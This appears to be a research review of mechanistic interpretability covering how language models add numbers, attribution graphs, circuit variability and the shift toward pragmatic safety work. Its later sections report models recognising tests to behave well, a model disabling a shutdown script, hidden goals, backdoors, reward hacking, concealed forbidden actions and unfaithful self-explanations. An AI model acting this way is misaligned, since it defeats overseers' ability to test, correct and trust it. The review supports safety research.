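*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that these models add using Fourier features, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. The MLP layers mostly use slow waves, which change little from one number to the next, to approximate the size of the answer. The attention layers mostly use fast waves to compute remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even. Models trained on addition from scratch used only the slow waves and were less accurate. Starting with embeddings from a model already trained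 on text fixed this, so training on general text seems to give models a useful way of representing numbers.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes the representation more precisely in three models with about 6 to 8 billion weights. Each number n has a position on a line and on several circles:

    n, cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)    for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring. The models then add by rotation, with the clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, the positions on the circles, in fractions of a turn, are:

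| Period T | 36 | 59 | Total | Position of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1 full turn | 0 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 1 turn and 5/10 | 5/10 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | 95/100 |

The position on the line distinguishes 95 from 195, which the circles can't do. Without noise, the line alone would be enough for perfect arithmetic, since 36 + 59 is 95 steps along it. The paper conjectures that models also use circles because the line is too noisy. An error of two steps on the line changes the last digit, whereas neighbouring numbers on the circle with period 10 are a tenth of a turn apart, which makes them easier to distinguish.

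The periods of the circles in language models match the decimal system, whereas the frequencies in the modular-addition network varied with its random starting weights. The circle with period 10 represents a number's last digit, and the one with period 2 represents whether the number is odd or even.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) examines individual neurons and reaches a seemingly different conclusion. It describes a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron detects a simple pattern and raises the logits of the answers that fit it. One neuron, for example, raises the logits of "5", "05" and "005", and the paper classifies it under both a numerical range (results from 4 to 6) and a pattern of digits. No such neuron can do a sum alone. But if some neurons raise the logits of answers from 90 to 99 and others raise the logits of answers ending in 5, both groups raise the logit of 95,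 which ends up highest.

These findings come mostly from models that treat a short number as a single token. Zhang and colleagues note that Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 split numbers into digits, and such models may need a different method, because they have to produce the first digit of an answer before the last.

### Attribution graphs

The studies above each looked for a particular kind of component. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, instead trace whichever features are active on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* sets out the method on an 18-layer model, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. It has six steps:

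1. Replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features are easier to interpret than neurons. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and measure what the transcoder gets wrong. Add the difference back in as "error nodes", and fix every attention pattern at the value it had in the original run.
3. Calculate how much each active feature, error node and input token contributes directly to each later feature and to the logits. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph.
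4. Prune the graph by removing nodes and arrows with little influence on the output.
5. Group features with related meanings by hand.
6. Change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Fixing the attention patterns makes step 3 possible, because the input to each feature is then a sum. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features that promote capital cities, and 1 from an error node. Half of its input comes from the Texas features, and a sixth is unexplained.

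Lindsey and colleagues used this method to study how the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains two routes to the answer. In one, the model works out the state first, as features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The other is a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, consistent with a memorised link between them.

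The researchers then suppressed the Dallas features in the original model. The Texas features weakened, while those promoting capitals hardly changed, as expected from the graph. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer.

However, some of the agreement in such tests is automatic. The researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that the responses of earlier features match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, where the procedure doesn't guarantee a match.

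Lindsey and colleagues found that the model can plan a rhyme before it starts a line, although they had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. In a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before it. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the likely last word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no features for the planned words.

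### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and the researchers say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Fixing the attention patterns is a serious limitation because a graph can then show what information a head moved from one word to another, but not why the head attended to that word. In the name circuit, S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so a graph that treats this attention as fixed would leave out the most important step. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) later extended the method to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

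Error nodes are another gap, because they make the replacement model match the original on the prompt but nobody can interpret them. If much of the influence on an answer passes through error nodes, the graph shows that the explanation is incomplete, but an unfamiliar mechanism could still be hidden in them.

The features that remain also depend on the transcoder, which may combine or split concepts differently from the model. Grouping features by hand simplifies the description further. Researchers can now check such choices on models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* describes tools that its researchers have used on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss replications by researchers from five organisations.

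### 36 + 59, and what the model says about it

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One combines features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60 to get a total of about 92. The other combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get an answer ending in 5. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both.

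When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The paths in the graph don't work this way. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn addition itself without such guidance.

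A model's description of its method is therefore another output that needs explaining, and it may come from a different mechanism than the answer did. This one example can't show how often such descriptions are wrong. It also doesn't apply directly to a model that writes out its steps before answering, because the model can use the written steps to calculate the answer. The graph is also incomplete, so it can't rule out a carrying step elsewhere in the model.

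### Whether the accounts of arithmetic conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from describing the same computation at different levels. Suppose a neuron receives a wave with period 10 that peaks at results ending in 5. The wave's value is 1 for those results, 0.81 for results ending in 4 or 6, and lower for the rest. If the neuron subtracts 0.85 and replaces negative values with zero, it is active only for results ending in 5. Researchers would see part of a circle if they studied the waves, or a heuristic for the last digit if they studied the neurons. Similarly, a wave with period 100 and a cut-off of 0.95 can produce a neuron that is active from 90 to 99 and from 190 to 199.

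The two paths for 36 + 59 are consistent with this account. The rough total resembles the slow waves or the position on the line, and the last digit resembles the circle with period 10. Like the modular-addition network, the models combine several pieces of partial information, and only the correct answer matches them all.

The accounts still differ on how general the method is. Rotation works for every pair of numbers, whereas a collection of heuristics can have gaps. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* links errors to weaker support for the correct answer, as one would expect if too few heuristics cover a particular sum. But noisy rotation could also produce errors on some sums, so errors alone don't show which account is right. The studies also used different models, and a single model may use more than one method. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language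 models typically run general mechanisms alongside simple heuristics.

In real text, a model often has to find the numbers before it can add them. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studies this in a two-layer transformer that adds modulo 59. The model's inputs resemble "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19", where the answer is 36. The attention layers look up the value of b, and the MLP layer then adds the two numbers with waves. The same MLP layer does this whether the input gives a number directly or through a variable. Given only pairs of numbers, without the surrounding sequence, the MLP layer added 99.94% of them correctly.

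Sharing the addition circuit helps explain why the network was right 99.4% of the time on pairs of numbers it had never added in any form. With only 512 neurons, the network is much closer to the toy networks than to Claude, but researchers could look for the same arrangement in larger models, where several ways of retrieving numbers might use a single addition circuit.

### One behaviour, several circuits

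Even a full explanation of how one language model does a task might not apply to another. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million weights. The runs differed only in their random seed, and each model got 91–99% of the name prompts right.

The researchers asked how many attention heads carry the answer at the last word. They called a set of heads sufficient if patching in those heads' activations from another prompt switched the model to that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. The smallest sufficient set had one head in two models, two heads in four models, and three heads in three models. In the remaining model, the smallest sufficient set that the search found had five heads.

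The mechanism can also change during training without any obvious change in behaviour. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the share of prompts on which the best single head could carry the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. These counts cover only the last stage of the task, so they aren't directly comparable with the 26 heads in the full name circuit.

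Larger models vary too. He, Wu and colleagues tested seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. A model with 1.5 billion weights needed exactly two heads to name a country's capital, while models from the same family with 0.5 and 3 billion weights each needed three. All three were at least 99.9% accurate. The number of heads therefore doesn't simply grow with model size.

Models may be more alike in the directions that control their answers. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked for a small set of directions that control the choice of name in six models (three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5). Reversing the signal along these directions made the wrong name more likely than the right one in every model. There was no natural cut-off for the number of directions, so the researchers included as many as it took to control the answer. The result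 shows that each model has such directions, but not that the models calculate the signal in the same way.

### From chosen prompts to general behaviour

Researchers can make quite reliable claims about a chosen set of prompts, but testing a circuit on 100 prompts often isn't enough. In six GPT-2-type models, He, Wu and colleagues found that when a claim was false by half a percentage point, a 100-prompt test still accepted it 38% of the time. They instead kept drawing new prompts until the evidence was strong enough to limit the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%. This procedure confirmed 220 of the 223 claims they tested on seven larger models.

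But such a guarantee covers only prompts drawn in the same way as those tested. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates, and adding three words to a template exposed behaviour that their circuit couldn't explain. A component may also have different roles on different prompts. Induction heads normally help a model continue a repeated sequence, but in the name circuit they help indicate where the first "John" is.

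Attribution graphs have a similar limitation. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs, meaning that each shows a mechanism operating in a particular context. The trace of "rabbit" shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme in advance. It doesn't show how often the model does so, or whether it plans ahead when it isn't writing poetry.

Showing that a model lacks a mechanism is even harder. If a mechanism is active on one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time. Researchers could test any number of prompts built from a few templates and never activate it.

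## What reverse engineering has delivered in practice

Understanding a network should help people do something useful, such as find a behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Barez and colleagues organise their survey around whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They say it isn't clear that current methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly. Researchers also need to compare practical results with those of simpler methods, because reading a model's answers or rewording a prompt takes almost no effort.

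### Uncovering hidden behaviour

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in activation space for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it from the activations as the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Adding or subtracting a direction in this way is called steering.

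Looking inside the model partly fixed tests that had stopped measuring alignment. But the researchers only needed a direction that influences the behaviour. They didn't have to know how the model recognises a test, or how that recognition changes what it does. Steering only partly solved the problem, so 8% may not be the rate at which the model would misbehave if it detected no sign of a test.

In other work, researchers look for behaviour that others have planted in a model. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Anthropic later gave AI agents a similar task with the same model. Agents with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language found the root cause of the misalignment more effectively than the baselines. They could succeed without the training data that had caused the misalignment, which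 matters because an auditor with that data might find the goal just by reading it.

The tool doesn't divide the network into components or trace a computation. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the tool may describe thoughts the model never had. This is a bigger problem for a monitor that has to raise alarms by itself than for an auditor, who can check a doubtful description in other ways.

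Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons instead. They compared each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original. Some of the further-trained models had backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison pointed to the neurons behind the new behaviour and helped an auditor identify that behaviour. The further training had mostly reused what the neurons already did, so descriptions of the original neurons remained useful.

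Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that had gone through "unlearning", which is training intended to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and studying the neurons helped to show how. Looking inside the model is useful here because a low test score alone doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or hidden. Rewording the questions or retraining the model might also reveal the difference.

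### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them mainly by how well they reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team calls this a significant tactical error. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error would make possible.

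The team learned more from practical tasks. It predicted, largely wrongly, that a probe built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe. The prediction seemed plausible because if the harmful requests in a training set happen to be longer than the harmless ones, an ordinary probe might learn to detect length, while a probe limited to a few features might have to rely on one for explosives. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models, and they didn't beat simple steering on Sonnet 4.5. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda uses the Sonnet 4.5 case to argue for testing methods on concrete tasks.

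The team still considers sparse autoencoders a powerful way to discover things that nobody was looking for. For example, they revealed that models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing. The team thinks researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for it. These results are therefore evidence against using sparse autoencoders to study things researchers have already identified, but they don't show that neurons or pieces of the weights would fail in the same way.

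Steering can fail too. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting such models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone worried about a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

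So a direction that helps detect a behaviour won't necessarily help control it. Hewitt accepts that steering and simple probes often work well, but advises researchers to evaluate each intervention by its results rather than rely on the idea that directions correspond to concepts.

### When simpler methods are enough

In other cases the internal method works, but something easier works as well or better. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still. For steering, neurons were about as good as trained methods. Neurons need no further training or labels, so they may be most useful when nobody has collected examples of the behaviour.

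In one example, the DeepMind team didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems in a computer terminal. Its instructions included a warning that the computer would shut down if the model requested the next problem before finishing them all. Even after being asked to allow the shutdown, the model sometimes disabled a script to prevent it.

When the researchers read the written reasoning of a model that seemed to be protecting itself, they found that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They had been prepared to use more elaborate methods, but stopped because this one had worked.

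That result shows only that reverse engineering would have taken a lot of work to get the answer, not that it would have failed. The result also depends on the model writing down the reasoning that matters.

### Two laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in December 2025, and Anthropic's team announced its own on December 3, 2026, in the post *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

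| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier aim | Reverse engineer neural networks completely | Fully understand models by decomposing them into components |
| Gave up | Complete reverse engineering as the team's goal, and sparse autoencoders as a priority | Full decomposition as the team's main focus |
| Kept | Probes, steering, sparse autoencoders for discovery, and work on new methods where simple ones fall short | Study of internal activations, and basic science of how models think and generalise |
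| Now works on | Safety problems, with a measurable task to check progress on each | Detecting misalignment that models don't put into words, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour |

The DeepMind team, led by Nanda, had two main reasons: rapid progress in AI had created new problems to work on, and the useful results so far had come from very incomplete understanding, while near-complete reverse engineering still felt far out of reach. The team says it can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time, and it doesn't want everyone to stop. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, went further, writing that the most ambitious vision was "probably dead" and that Nanda saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

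The team also became wary of toy models, and even of GPT-2 Small, because researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't carry over to the most capable models. It doesn't reject such projects, but it expects a more convincing case for them. A project on the modular-addition network, which Nanda had helped reverse engineer, would have to meet that higher standard.

Anthropic's reasons are more about urgency. Lindsey writes that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.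 The shutdown investigation relied on reading written reasoning, so this easier method may work less well on newer models.

The team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That preference is a reason to postpone a slow project, but it doesn't show that the project would fail. It also makes looking inside models more important, even though the team no longer focuses mainly on explaining them completely.

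### The dispute over full understanding

Some critics think the original goal was a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that complex systems are hard to explain from the bottom up. If they are right, more time and better components won't be enough to reach that goal. After the DeepMind announcement, one sceptic, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of safety problems, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

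A more detailed objection, from a reply to Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), is that a large model absorbs so much of the world's detail that no person could keep all of it in mind. Someone might instead answer one question at a time, but to be certain of an answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it.

The commenter thinks even approximate answers, a more modest aim, are hard to get in practice because components compensate for one another or work against the main mechanism. In GPT-2 Small's name circuit, the backup name movers do the first and the negative name movers do the second. The commenter also doubts that seeking approximate answers would differ much from pragmatic work, but wants some researchers to continue the ambitious work.

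Gao, who co-wrote the OpenAI study of sparse transformers, gives two reasons to aim for full understanding. The first is that it helps when several explanations fit the same behaviour, for example when a model may be scheming. Gao compares this to fixing a program. A programmer can print a few values at a time and guess what is wrong, or use a debugger to inspect the program as it runs and discover several mistaken assumptions at once.

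The second reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones. People who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail. Without that knowledge, they are like someone changing settings at random until a broken program runs again. Another reply to Gao adds that training a model against a detector may cause it to evade the detector. A deeper explanation could help developers correct the cause instead.

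Gao thinks progress towards full understanding is measurable. The name circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, while circuits in sparse transformers need only about six channels and neurons in total for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI trained the sparse transformers to be easy to interpret. The next target is a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, which could help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2.

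Gao also reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests. Gao sees this as room for improvement, but a critic could take it as evidence that the methods fail. The score is consistent with both readings, because a method that needs ten more years and one that will never work would both get zero today. Gao and colleagues concede that mechanistic work has so far been less immediately useful than other approaches, and that the path from low-level details to complex behaviour is long.

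Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, is more optimistic. Cammarata argues that if neurons are already readable, researchers can study networks directly and use AI agents to run experiments on a large scale. Goodfire's *intentional design* compares current training to steering a bus with a fogged-up rear-view mirror and a loose steering wheel, and proposes using interpretability to guide what models learn. A more modest practical result from the company, *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), describes probes that detect when a model is earning a high score by cheating. Like the steering of Sonnet 4.5, these probes require a readable signal but not an explanation of how the model produces it.

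The strongest claim for understanding a model's mechanisms is that it lets people predict what the model will do in new situations. testingthewaters traces this hope to Elhage and colleagues, who suggested in 2021 that reverse engineering might reveal the safety problems of models that don't exist yet. In the best example so far, which is much smaller in scope, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that their sparse model would mishandle long nested lists.

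Researchers can also predict a model's behavior without knowing the mechanism behind it. The DeepMind team correctly guessed how Gemini would respond to a clearer prompt just by reading what it had written. Knowing the mechanism matters more when two explanations agree on every test run so far but disagree about an untried situation.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that researchers may never get that far if they have to beat methods that take less work on every task, because only work that scores well will survive, whether or not it explains anything. The DeepMind team had already argued that a task can itself test understanding, for example by requiring researchers to find a hidden goal or make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. The prediction about long lists would qualify, although it came from the kind of small model that the team now expects researchers to justify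 using.
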